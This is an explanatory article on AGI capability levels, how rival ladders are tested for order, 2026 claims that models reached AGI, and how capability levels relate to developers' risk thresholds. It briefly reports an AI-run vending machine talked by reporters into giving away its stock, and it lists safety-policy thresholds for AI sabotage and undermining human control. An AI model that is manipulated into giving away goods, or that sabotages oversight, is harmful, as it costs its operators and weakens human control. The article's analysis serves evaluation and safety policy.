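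One compromise is to publish a level together with the system's weakest ability, which adds only a few words. "Competent AGI, with learning at the 20th percentile" fits in a headline, and an employer who expects the system to learn on the job would see that it learns poorly. This label would make a system look worse than it is when its one weakness hardly matters in use, and it wouldn't distinguish that system from one with several weaknesses. Attaching the full profile makes both problems manageable, and this combination is probably the best default for a public rating.

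### A report for the example system

The rater should choose the aggregation rule before testing begins, because anyone who sees the example's profile first can pick a rule to justify any level from Emerging to Expert. The report below uses an 80% share, and its scores, test details and margin of error are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Headline | Competent AGI (DeepMind Level 2), with learning at the 20th percentile |
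| System | Example Model 1.0 with web search and a code interpreter, tested in November 2026 |
| Comparison group | Adults with the relevant skill, using the same tools |
| Aggregation rule | At least 80% of abilities at or above the level's cut-off |
| Result | 8 of 10 abilities at or above the 50th percentile |
| Abilities below the cut-off | Metacognition (40th), learning (20th) |
| Full profile | Generation 99, problem solving 97, reasoning 95, memory 92, perception 90, executive functions 85, attention 70, social cognition 55, metacognition 40, learning 20 |
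| Level under other rules | Emerging AGI by the minimum or a 90% share; Expert AGI by a share of half |
| Closest call | Social cognition at the 55th percentile, give or take 8 points; below the 50th, the system would be Emerging AGI |
| Not tested | Physical skills, languages other than English, tasks longer than one day |

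## Checking whether capabilities arrive in the order a ladder assumes

Anyone who hears that a system is at Level 4 will probably assume that it can also do everything at Levels 1 to 3. On Google DeepMind's grid, arithmetic guarantees this, whatever researchers discover about AI. Percentiles lie on one scale, so a system at the 90th percentile of skilled adults on a task has necessarily passed the 50th. The same goes for the overall level if the rater requires the same share of tasks at every level, since a system that is Expert at 80% of tasks must be at least Competent at those tasks.

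OpenAI's five levels run from Chatbots through Reasoners, Agents and Innovators to Organizations, but nothing in the definitions makes innovation come after agency. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has helped biologists for years. It arguably meets the short description of Level 4, "AI that can aid in invention", but fails Level 1 because it can't hold a conversation. OpenAI could answer that the levels apply only to general systems, but that wouldn't explain their order.

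### Manheim's objection

David Manheim, an AI policy researcher, criticised the order of OpenAI's five levels in 2024, in response to Bloomberg's report on them. He argued that they describe different applications of AI, or different routes its development might take, and that calling them levels was confused. Using them to track progress implies that OpenAI knows what each stage requires and has reason to expect the stages in that order, and Manheim doubted both.

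He drew his examples from human life. Many people can act on someone's behalf for days but couldn't solve a problem that needs a doctorate, so he questioned why Level 3 should come after Level 2. He also found it odd to put Organizations above both Reasoners and Innovators, since organisations without a single PhD run grocery stores, taxi companies and factories. He wrote that GPT-5, then unreleased, might be an innovator that couldn't work independently for several days, or an organisation that couldn't innovate.

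The comparison with people has a weakness. A shop manager without a doctorate still remembers last week's deliveries and notices an empty shelf, while an AI system that solves doctoral problems may do neither. A machine can have one ability without the others that accompany it in people. But this is a reason to distrust any order based on reasoning alone, including OpenAI's.

One reply is that the order describes a product plan. OpenAI's releases at first followed that order, with ChatGPT in November 2022, its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and a web-browsing agent called Operator in January 2025. A company can sensibly plan its products in one order even if others are possible. But if the levels are stages in OpenAI's business, placing a system at Level 4 doesn't show that it can do what Level 3 requires.

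The better reply is that the order reflects typical difficulty. Inventing something usually takes long stretches of trial and error, so a system that can't keep working for days will seldom invent much. The ladder is still useful if exceptions are rare. Unlike the product plan, this is a testable claim about AI systems.

### A test from the social sciences

Louis Guttman, a social scientist, developed the standard test for whether capabilities arrive in a fixed order in the 1940s. On a Guttman, or cumulative, scale, passing a level implies passing all the lower ones, so you can tell from the number of levels a system has passed which ones they are. *The Use of Electronic Data Capture Tools in Clinical Trials*, an earlier application to software, used the scale to rate systems for collecting trial data, on the reasoning that a system with advanced features also has the basic ones.

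Few real scales are perfectly cumulative, so researchers count the exceptions. The coefficient of reproducibility is

R = 1 − *E* / (*N* × *L*)

where *N* is the number of systems, *L* the number of levels and *E* the number of errors. The usual minimum is 0.90, which Linacre (2000), in *Guttman Coefficients and Rasch Data*, traces to Guttman's work of 1950. An error is a result that differs from what the system's number of passes predicts. A system with three passes should have passed Levels 1, 2 and 3. If it passed 1, 2 and 4 instead, it has two errors, an unexpected failure at Level 3 and an unexpected pass at Level 4.

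Here are six invented systems on OpenAI's levels:

| System | 1: Chatbots | 2: Reasoners | 3: Agents | 4: Innovators | 5: Organizations | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | 0 |
| B | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | 0 |
| C | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail | 2 |
| D | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | 0 |
| E | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | 2 |
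| F | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | 0 |

System C is an agent that can't reason at doctoral level, and System E is Manheim's innovator that can't work independently. Together they produce four errors in 30 results, so R = 1 − 4/30, or about 0.87, which is just below the minimum.

It would pass if errors were counted differently. Linacre explains that common statistical packages place systems by their number of passes, as above, whereas Guttman arranged the data to minimize errors. By Guttman's method, C and E have one error each, because changing one result would put either in order, and R rises to 0.93.

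The coefficient also rises if the ladder has levels that no system reaches. Suppose OpenAI added two levels above Organizations and all six systems failed both. There would still be four errors, now in 42 results, and R would be just over 0.90. To correct for this, Herbert Menzel proposed in 1953 that the errors be divided instead by the largest number that could have occurred given how many passes there were. He suggested a minimum of about 0.60 to 0.65 for this stricter measure.

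The choice of systems also affects the result. In Linacre's simulations, only samples with a wide range of ability reached 0.90. Six leading models released in the same autumn might therefore fail the test even if the levels were in the right order of difficulty.

Developmental psychologists use the same test to find out whether children acquire skills in a fixed order. *Scaling of Early Social Cognitive Skills in Typically Developing Infants and Children* found a sequence in the whole group's pass rates, but individual children might not have followed it, so the researchers also ran a Guttman analysis. Similarly, the first AI agent might appear before the first AI innovator even if many later innovators were poor agents.

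The psychologists also merged tasks that were about equally hard, counting a pass on either task as a pass on the merged one. If Agents and Innovators were merged in the table, System E would fit the ladder and two errors would remain in 24 results, for an R of 0.92. The ladder would then pass, but it would no longer predict whether innovation follows agency.

Raters must agree on pass marks before they can run this test on real systems, because every cell in the table needs a yes or a no. OpenAI's description of an agent leaves unclear whether a system passes by completing one job of several days or must complete most such jobs. Raters would also have to keep the test setup constant, since changing it can be enough to turn a fail into a pass.

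### A year of proofs

The clearest evidence that AI has reached Level 4 comes from mathematics, where AI produced new results in 2026. Earlier, in October 2025, an OpenAI vice president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems. The executive deleted the post after the mathematician who maintained the list of problems pointed out that the model had found existing solutions in the literature, as Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) recounts.

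| Date (2026) | Result | How the work was done |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Erdős unit distance conjecture resolved | OpenAI language model |
| 1 August | Ten open problems solved, one dating from 1999 | Internal OpenAI model |
| 5 September | Navier–Stokes problem solved | Internal OpenAI model running as many agents for about 88 hours |
| October | Hundreds of results released at once | OpenAI, mostly from a single prompt each |
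| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis proved | Anthropic mathematician working with Claude for months |

The Navier–Stokes problem, which had been open for about 90 years, is whether smooth fluid motion in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that it can, along with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Levent Alpöge released a proof of it as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the statement and proof as correct, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it.

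Sources differ on the size of the October release. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, puts it at 706 significant results, while Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a Quanta Magazine report that gives 377.

Two of these successes support opposite views about the order in which capabilities arrive. Agents produced the Navier–Stokes proof. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) gives their number as 10,000, and *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account that they reached the solution about 88 hours after the first agents started. That is more than three and a half days, so innovation did depend on long independent work in this case, as the typical-difficulty reply predicts. The Riemann proof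 came from repeated, expert-guided sessions with Claude. This supports Manheim, since a system can evidently contribute to a major invention while a person decides what to try next.

The proofs also show that an order of difficulty is hard to guess in advance. According to Williams, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Forecasters with strong track records had given a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026.

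### Office work and shopkeeping

Results on ordinary work from the same months were much weaker. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) collected the scores that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra in September:

| Benchmark | Kind of work | Score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Using a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Work by agents | 59.3% |
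| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line tasks | 57.9% |
| AutomationBench | Office automation | 41.4% |

All five scores are for one model, as a test of order requires. They can't be placed on a common ladder, because each benchmark's designers chose how hard to make it. A score of 41.4% on difficult office tasks might reflect more ability than 90% on easy ones. But the scores do show that near-perfect results on very hard mathematics don't guarantee near-perfect results on office work, which most people would find far easier to learn.

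Trials in real businesses went worse. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, put an AI manager called Luna in charge of a shop in San Francisco. By September the shop had lost $62,000 in four months, and Huxiu reports that Luna fell behind on the rent and approved leave too readily. In August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten a policy it wrote. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) adds that people reviewed and carried out the dismissal, and that such agents have difficulty acting without a direct prompt.

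A café in Stockholm run by another AI manager, Mona, was also unprofitable. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, November 2026) reported that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

AIs had run vending machines before these trials. Anthropic tried this about a year earlier, with poor commercial results, according to Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*. Another AI-run machine went bankrupt after reporters talked the AI into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

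The losses alone are weak evidence, because new shops often lose money and there was no human-managed shop nearby for comparison. The forgotten policy is more informative, because a bad location can't explain it. Luna also ran on Claude models, while the Navier–Stokes proof came from an unreleased OpenAI model that nobody has tested at running a shop. AGI Society warns against crediting one system with what several have done, and the same caution applies to failures.

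### What the record does to OpenAI's order

Whether AI has reached Level 4 before Level 3 depends almost entirely on the pass marks. The table combines results from the best AI systems of late 2026 because no single system has a result in every row.

| Level | Lenient pass mark | Strict pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 3: Agents | Has finished one job lasting several days: **pass** | Finishes 80% of such jobs unaided: **fail** |
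| 4: Innovators | Has helped produce one major discovery: **pass** | Innovates in open-ended fields as well as in mathematics: **not shown** |
| 5: Organizations | Handles a small shop's staff and stock with some human help: **pass** | Runs the shop alone at a profit: **fail** |

A rater who is lenient throughout passes AI at every level, and one who is strict throughout stops it before Level 3, so neither finds the levels out of order. Only a rater who is strict about agents and lenient about innovators would, but there is a decent case for rating that way. OpenAI tried its model on every open Millennium problem and a few others, and proving just one was enough to make history, but an agent that got only one of several jobs right would be useless to most customers.

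GPT-6 Astra is still far from Level 3 in reliability. Huxiu reports that it can work independently for 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at an 80% success rate. The best AI of 2026 is therefore System E under the stricter mark for agents.

### Progress where answers can be checked

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. Both kinds of task can fall within the same OpenAI level. Writing a research paper and proving the Riemann hypothesis both belong at Level 4, yet AI failed at the first and succeeded at the second within a few months.

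The likely mechanism is feedback. Lean accepts or rejects a proof in full, so a system can make thousands of attempts and discard the wrong ones, and developers can train it on the results. A shop manager who orders the wrong stock sees poor sales weeks later, and even then can't be sure whether the stock, the price or the weather was to blame. If this is right, a ladder ordered by how quickly and reliably a system can check its work would predict progress better than one that runs from agents to innovators.

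But that can't be the whole explanation, because the tasks in AutomationBench also have results that can be scored, as the 41.4% shows. What matters may be whether the system can check its own work along the way, but the scores don't test that. Williams raises another possibility, that the intelligence needed for the Riemann hypothesis doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, so a model could prove famous theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

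Agents that work for days on open-ended projects are evidence against both explanations. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who had early access to GPT-6 Astra, found that it could work on one job for several days. His example was a walk-through model of the ancient Library of Alexandria, with readable scrolls and competing accounts of the library's destruction. Making it took programming, historical research, design and storytelling, and no program can test whether the result is good.

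Astra also seems better at recognising when it lacks information. OpenAI asked Astra and an earlier model to build a job-hunting website for someone changing careers. The earlier model worked for more than 13 minutes without asking anything, while Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person was moving to, a question no automatic checker would have prompted.

Huxiu points out that nearly all such success stories come from OpenAI's partners or people with early access. They are also single cases, and a model that fails at half of its 12-hour jobs will still complete some impressive ones. So Mollick's library is good evidence that AI can do open-ended work lasting days, which is all the lenient mark for Level 3 requires, but it doesn't help much in estimating how likely the next such project is to succeed.

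## Judging a developer's claim to have reached a level

An announcement that a model has reached a level seldom includes the pass marks. Anyone who has to act on it must first work out what the developer has claimed, and only then ask whether it is true. Seven questions help:

1. Which scheme is the speaker using, and which edition of it?
2. Which system does the claim cover, including its tools and the version that customers get?
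3. Which tests support the claim, and in what test setup?
4. Which people did the testers compare the system with?
5. Who certified the result?
6. Who gains if others believe it?
7. What result would have counted as failure?

When a developer leaves a question unanswered, the claim may still be true, but listeners have to guess the answer and may guess differently. The seventh question matters most, because a claim that no result could have contradicted gives no information about the system.

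### Altman puts o1 at Level 2

In September 2024, shortly after OpenAI released its reasoning model o1, Sam Altman went through the company's five levels at a T-Mobile investor event. In *Sam Altman says OpenAI's o1 Models Will Accelerate the Path*, McKay lists Chatbots as the "current state" and Reasoners as "emerging with O1", and reports that Altman expected Level 2 to lead quickly to Level 3.

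Altman was firmer in October at DevDay, OpenAI's developer conference. Asked how close the company was to AGI, he named the five levels and said "we clearly got to level two with O1", according to the transcript of a video, *OpenAI: 'We Just Reached Human-level Reasoning'*. He added that o1 didn't feel "AGI-like in a few important ways", and that OpenAI would be able to take the next step, to agents, "in the not distant future".

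Altman was clearly referring to the scheme that employees had seen in July, since he recited its level names. The fuller wording of Level 2 also specifies a comparison group of people with doctorates working without tools. But Altman cited no test that compared o1 with such people, and outsiders were trying the o1-preview version.

The video's narrator found evidence for and against Altman's claim. One of the creators of a science test on which people at doctoral level average about 60% thought it plausible that o1 was a fundamental improvement in reasoning. That supports a claim of progress over earlier models, but it doesn't show that o1 matches people. On SciCode, a set of 80 research problems that includes methods from Nobel Prize-winning work, o1-preview scored only 7.7%. This is weak evidence against Altman's claim, because Level 2 concerns *basic* problem-solving and the narrator thought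 SciCode better suited to Level 4. The narrator's own reasoning test, Simple Bench, is stronger evidence against it, because people outscored the models.

The narrator also proposed an informal measure, which was whether it is easier to write a reasoning problem that o1 would solve and an educated adult would not, or the reverse. By then, the first seemed easier. This is a fair way to compare overall ability, but it wouldn't satisfy Shane Legg's rule for minimal AGI, under which a system that fails one ordinary task doesn't qualify. Altman was probably right about many kinds of problem and wrong about some. OpenAI's description of Level 2 doesn't specify how many exceptions it allows.

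His forecast of Level 3 had no date, so nobody could show that he had missed it. OpenAI released Operator, its web-browsing agent, nearly four months later. Operator could take actions, which is all the short description of Level 3 requires, so under that wording the forecast came true quickly. The fuller wording requires several days of work, which Operator did not clearly meet.

OpenAI later used other terms for its milestones, such as the research intern of September 2026 and the "era" that its president, Greg Brockman, announced at the launch of GPT-6 Astra.

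### Did OpenAI declare AGI?

The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reported that Brockman had told journalists the model qualified as AGI. But Android Authority reported that OpenAI wasn't officially calling it AGI. Both reports are right, because Brockman was giving his own opinion rather than the company's position.

Brockman's claims varied in strength. Before the launch, he said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that "we're into the AGI era now", but added that the model to cross most people's threshold might be the previous one, Astra or the next one. He went further at the press briefing on 3 September, where he called it "reasonable" to regard Astra as the first AGI (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). Live Science's *OpenAI claims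 we've entered the AGI era* reports that he expected people looking back in a few years to date the creation of AGI to "about this time". He also said "I think we're there", but left it "up to the reader to decide for themselves".

When a journalist asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied, without saying yes, that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, according to the report that Siegler quotes. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6-Astra* describes "the most intelligent and aligned model in the world" and lists its benchmark results. The company's official account didn't use the term AGI either, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). OpenAI therefore made no formal declaration. Its president gave a personal opinion, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)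 reported it as one.

Such quotations are worth checking at their source. AGI Society, an organisation of AGI researchers, cites the Stratechery interview for Brockman's "For me personally, I do think we're there", but he said this at the briefing, not in the interview, where he was more cautious.

### The missing certifier and the missing test

OpenAI's board was once responsible for declaring AGI, and the October 2025 agreement with Microsoft added an outside check. As OpenAI described it, the two companies would continue to share revenue until an "expert panel verifies AGI". In February 2026 both companies said the process was unchanged, according to Willison's history of the clause. In April they agreed that OpenAI's payments would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". So there was a process for certifying AGI, at least on paper, until about four months before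 Astra came out.

The April change also affects who gains from a claim of AGI. Under the older agreement, verified AGI would have ended the revenue share, so a formal declaration could have been worth a great deal of money. By September, a declaration no longer had that direct value. Publicity was still valuable, since the Financial Times presented Astra as arriving ahead of a planned stock market listing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*.

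The US government examined Astra before its release, and Brockman said officials had asked for no changes. That review can't replace the panel because it was voluntary, the executive order behind it expressly gives officials no power to approve or block a model, and it didn't test for AGI.

Brockman didn't specify a definition, so reporters supplied their own. The Next Web used "generally smarter than humans" and attributed it to OpenAI's charter. Forlini wrote that OpenAI had once required a system to do *all* economically valuable work at least as well as humans, but the charter says *most*. A system that could do only 90% of the world's jobs would fail Forlini's version but might still meet the charter's.

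The obvious test of whether a system meets the charter's definition is GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of economically valuable work. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* notes that the launch materials left it out. The published case rested instead on tests of mathematics, games, coding and computer use, though the omission doesn't show that Astra did badly on GDPval.

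Astra also came in more than one version. OpenAI reserved the most advanced cybersecurity abilities for a small group of trusted partners, and the versions for business users and subscribers refuse such tasks. A perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill, therefore reflects abilities that most customers can't use. Anyone making a claim about Astra should specify whether they mean the model in OpenAI's laboratory or the product on sale.

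### Huang removes the hedge

On 6 September Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and congratulated OpenAI. He did not define AGI, but he wrote that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were coming. Chip counts describe what goes into a model and are not evidence of what it can do. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

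Huang had an obvious financial interest in the claim. Nvidia sold the chips and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. He was replying to Chase Lochmiller, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Lochmiller's company, Crusoe, built the data centre there and was raising about $3 billion at the time. The Next Web concedes that none of this makes the claim false. The post does not seem to have moved investors. Roytburg (2026) promises, in the headline of *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, to explain why "the market doesn't care".

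The Next Web contrasted Huang's post with an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the same day. The essay called for extreme caution and predicted voluntary slowdowns. The two are compatible, because someone who believed that AGI had arrived might consider that the best reason to slow down.

Consistency is a harder problem for Huang. TechSpot pointed out that he had declared AGI before, and if he was right then, Astra can't be the model that brought it about. TechSpot also noted that Astra trails Anthropic's Claude on some tests, so a definition loose enough to include Astra may also include Claude. An easy way to check whether a speaker has a real standard is to apply it to the previous model and to a competitor's.

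### One claim, six verdicts

Aguilera Briones's Definitional Alignment Framework for AGI (DAF-AGI) is a formal procedure for assessing rival definitions. It is for people who must decide whether to adopt someone else's definition, such as officials drafting a rule. It uses five criteria, each with an ordinal scale, to rate how suitable a definition is for settling a public dispute. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who profits from it, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can verify it, and who may revise it. The revision item usefully adds to the seven questions, because a developer that can change the threshold after seeing the score can always pass.

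The study then tested the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It judged the claim under five families of definitions and under a "deflationary" position that rejects the whole exercise. The verdicts below use evidence from 2024 and 2025, and the last column extends the same reasoning to Astra.

| Family | What counts as the achievement | Verdict on the claim | What a claim about Astra would need |
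|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Doing tasks well | Passes | Better results than an educated adult on many tasks |
| Capability ontology | A place on a map of capabilities, like DeepMind's grid | Does not pass | Percentiles among skilled adults on a wide range of tasks |
| Psychometric | A profile of human mental abilities | Does not pass | Adult scores in every domain, including long-term memory |
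| Skill acquisition | Learning new skills efficiently | Does not pass | Human efficiency at learning skills of every kind |
| Economic | Replacing human labour | Undecided | Evidence about most paid work |
| Deflationary | Nothing | Declines to answer yes or no | No evidence would settle it |

The claim is persuasive in large part because it mixes two families of standards. "Well-educated adult" comes from *A Definition of AGI*, which requires a system to match such a person in all of the paper's ten domains. "Many cognitive tasks" is a performance standard and is much easier to meet. Someone who hears both phrases together may think a system that has met only the easier standard has also met the harder one.

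The verdict on skill acquisition is now the most outdated. It relied on puzzles of which the best 2025 competition entry solved 24%. ARC Prize has since found that Astra, using OpenAI's own memory features, needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels. ARC Prize still does not call Astra AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched the benchmark, it warned that a near-perfect score would not be proof of AGI. That gave developers fair notice, but it also means the benchmark can only count against a claim to AGI, not establish one.

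DAF-AGI has had little testing. Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions, sorted them into families, scored them and wrote the claim to be judged, and says that other people still need to apply the procedure and compare their scores. Another rater might well disagree about the criteria. The verdicts are more reliable than the scores because a reader can check most of them directly. For instance, GPT-5's total of 57% in *A Definition of AGI* is plainly below the level of an educated adult.

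### Comparing Astra with older tests

On 10 September, AGI Society took the position that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI" and compared Astra directly with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. These include Turing's imitation game, Steve Wozniak's coffee test (making coffee in a stranger's kitchen) and Nils Nilsson's employment test (doing the jobs people do for pay). They also include ten very different tasks from Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, who would treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality.

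Astra had results for reasoning, computer use, software engineering and science, but nobody had tested it on some of the other abilities in these proposals. An old test at least couldn't have been designed to favour or disadvantage Astra.

In the comparison, AGI Society also points out that a stronger internal model produced OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it, so the proof is better evidence of what OpenAI can build than of what Astra can do. A reader could easily credit Astra with the proof because OpenAI presented it within days of the AGI claims.

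AGI Society's own table departs slightly from this rule. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which measures whether a machine can create something its designers can't explain, it lists "prior GPT evidence" instead of a result for Astra. Using evidence from a weaker predecessor is safer than using evidence from a stronger relative, since new models usually keep most of the old ones' abilities. But Astra's performance is still inferred, and someone could test it directly.

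### When usefulness matters more than a pass mark

Brockman's case for an "AGI era" doesn't depend on any of these tests. He told Stratechery that OpenAI had expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". He thinks it matters little whether a system remembers by writing notes or by changing its weights, as long as it learns what its user needs. At the briefing he emphasised computer use most. Earlier agents needed a purpose-built connection to each program, whereas a model that works through the screen, keyboard and mouse can in principle use any software a person can. This is a better argument for generality than a score on a set of puzzles.

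Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, compares the claim to dating the start of the smartphone era, which began with phones that lacked most of today's features. He calls Astra only "proto-AGI", but argues that schools can't wait for agreement, since a system could make their assumptions obsolete without satisfying every definition of AGI. Ben Goertzel, a sceptic, told Musser that Astra does nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster. He meant this partly as a criticism, but it also gives the claim some support, since an employer might value the speed.

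Forrester, a consultancy, goes further, arguing that AGI has arrived in a barely competent form and that critics keep changing the standard. It complains that Marcus helped to write *A Definition of AGI* but answered Huang with the ten tasks instead of that paper's definition. Several of the tasks look to Forrester more like tests of superintelligence. The complaint is reasonable if most adults would also fail eight of the ten. Someone who denies that a system is AGI should answer the same questions as someone who asserts it, including what result would change their mind.

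For a school planning next year's lessons, usefulness is probably the better guide. It is less helpful to a court or a regulator, who may need a yes or no on a particular date. But usefulness can have a pass mark too. OpenAI could have claimed, for example, that the version of Astra sold to subscribers beats experienced workers on at least 80% of GDPval's tasks, as judged by graders the company didn't choose. It could also have promised to withdraw the claim if a repeat of the test fell short. The claim wouldn't cover work outside the benchmark, but anyone with the tasks and the money to hire graders could check it.

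## Capability levels and the risk thresholds in developers' safety policies

A risk threshold is a capability at which a developer's safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. Announcing that a model has reached a capability level, by contrast, doesn't require the developer to do anything. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google set thresholds for particular dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons, rather than for overall ability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of 12 developers' policies, lists eight that include conditions for halting development.

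### How a dangerous system can rank low

Suppose a company has built two systems, a biology model and a general assistant.

| | Biology model | General assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | Does all the work of a world-leading weapons specialist, and nothing else | Matches the median skilled adult at 95% of tasks, but has a layperson's grasp of biology and chemistry |
| DeepMind's grid | Level 4, narrow | Level 2, general: Competent AGI |
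| Anthropic's threshold for novel biological or chemical weapons | Crossed | Not crossed |

If a company added safeguards only when a system reached Competent AGI, it would apply them to a general-purpose assistant at that level but leave a specialized biology model open to anyone.

A high narrow level doesn't show that a system has crossed a risk threshold. AlphaFold is Superhuman at predicting protein shapes, but under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) a system crosses the threshold for novel weapons only if it can replace a scarce specialist throughout a project, not at one step. Another Anthropic threshold concerns significant help to someone with an undergraduate science degree, which an assistant might provide even if it knew only as much as the median biologist. The misuse thresholds in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) depend on how much harm a model adds compared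 with a world without generative AI. DeepMind's grid ranks systems against skilled people, so it can't show how much a system adds to what an unskilled person could do.

A general system's level on DeepMind's grid depends on how well it does most tasks, but a system can cross a risk threshold because of a single dangerous ability, even if it does everything else poorly.

| | General capability level | Risk threshold |
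|---|---|---|
| What the rater measures | Performance on a wide range of tasks | One dangerous ability |
| Suitable test setup | The same conditions for people and systems | The tools a determined attacker might add |
| When the tests are inconclusive | The rater has no grounds for the higher level | The developer may act as if the model had crossed |
| What follows | Nothing | Stronger safeguards |

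In 2023, Morris and colleagues hoped to connect capability levels with risk thresholds by listing the new risks that each level of AGI would bring. They expected, for instance, that Competent AGI might bring "rapid social change". This approach makes sense for harms that come from breadth, such as the loss of many kinds of job at once, but it works less well for weapons. They give the example of a system that masters chemical engineering before ethical reasoning. The danger depends on which skill the system acquires first, and two systems at the same level may have acquired their skills in opposite orders. Google's current policy instead uses separate thresholds for each danger.

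### Three sets of terms

In April 2025, OpenAI reduced the capability levels in its Preparedness Framework to two, High and Critical, so that each would correspond to specific duties. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one with Critical capability could open unprecedented new routes.

Google's main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels. To set one, the company identifies how a model could foreseeably lead to severe harm and the minimum capabilities the model would need to do so. Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened the definitions in September 2025 to identify the threats that deserve the strictest treatment. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels, which apply at lower levels of capability and cover harm that is significant but not severe.

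Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, have changed most. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the 2023 policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. Since October 2024 the term has referred only to the safeguards. In March 2025 Anthropic also dropped its commitment to define tests for each next level in advance because, it said, capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". The current version, 3.4, uses ASLs only for existing protections. For future models, it describes the argument for safety that a developer should be able to make, because Anthropic found fixed lists of controls too rigid.

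The companies also disagree about which abilities need a threshold.

| Danger | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Significant help for people with basic training; replacing scarce specialists | High and Critical | One critical level and a lower tracked level |
| Hacking | No threshold | High and Critical | One critical level |
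| Manipulation | No threshold | Handled outside the framework | One exploratory critical level |
| Automated AI research | Replacing all research staff, or doubling the pace of progress | High and Critical | Substantially faster progress; replacing any research team |
| Undermining human control | Ability and opportunity to commit serious sabotage | Under study | One tracked level |

Similar thresholds can have different boundaries. Anthropic's threshold for replacing research staff allows the AI to cost up to five times as much as the people, while Google's requires roughly comparable costs. An AI that could do all the research at three times the price of the staff would cross Anthropic's threshold but arguably not Google's. Some thresholds depend on how a system is used as well as what it can do. Anthropic's sabotage threshold applies to systems that people rely on heavily and give extensive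 access, and Google's threshold for faster progress requires that somebody has already used the model to speed up AI development.

### From a test result to a safeguard

Google assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. It sets an "alert threshold" below each Critical Capability Level so that it has warning if a model might reach that level before the next assessment. The tests include extra software and computing power because attackers may work harder than the company's testers to draw out a dangerous ability. If a model reaches the alert threshold, Google examines it more closely and prepares a response plan. If the model has reached the critical level, Google also prepares a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing it.

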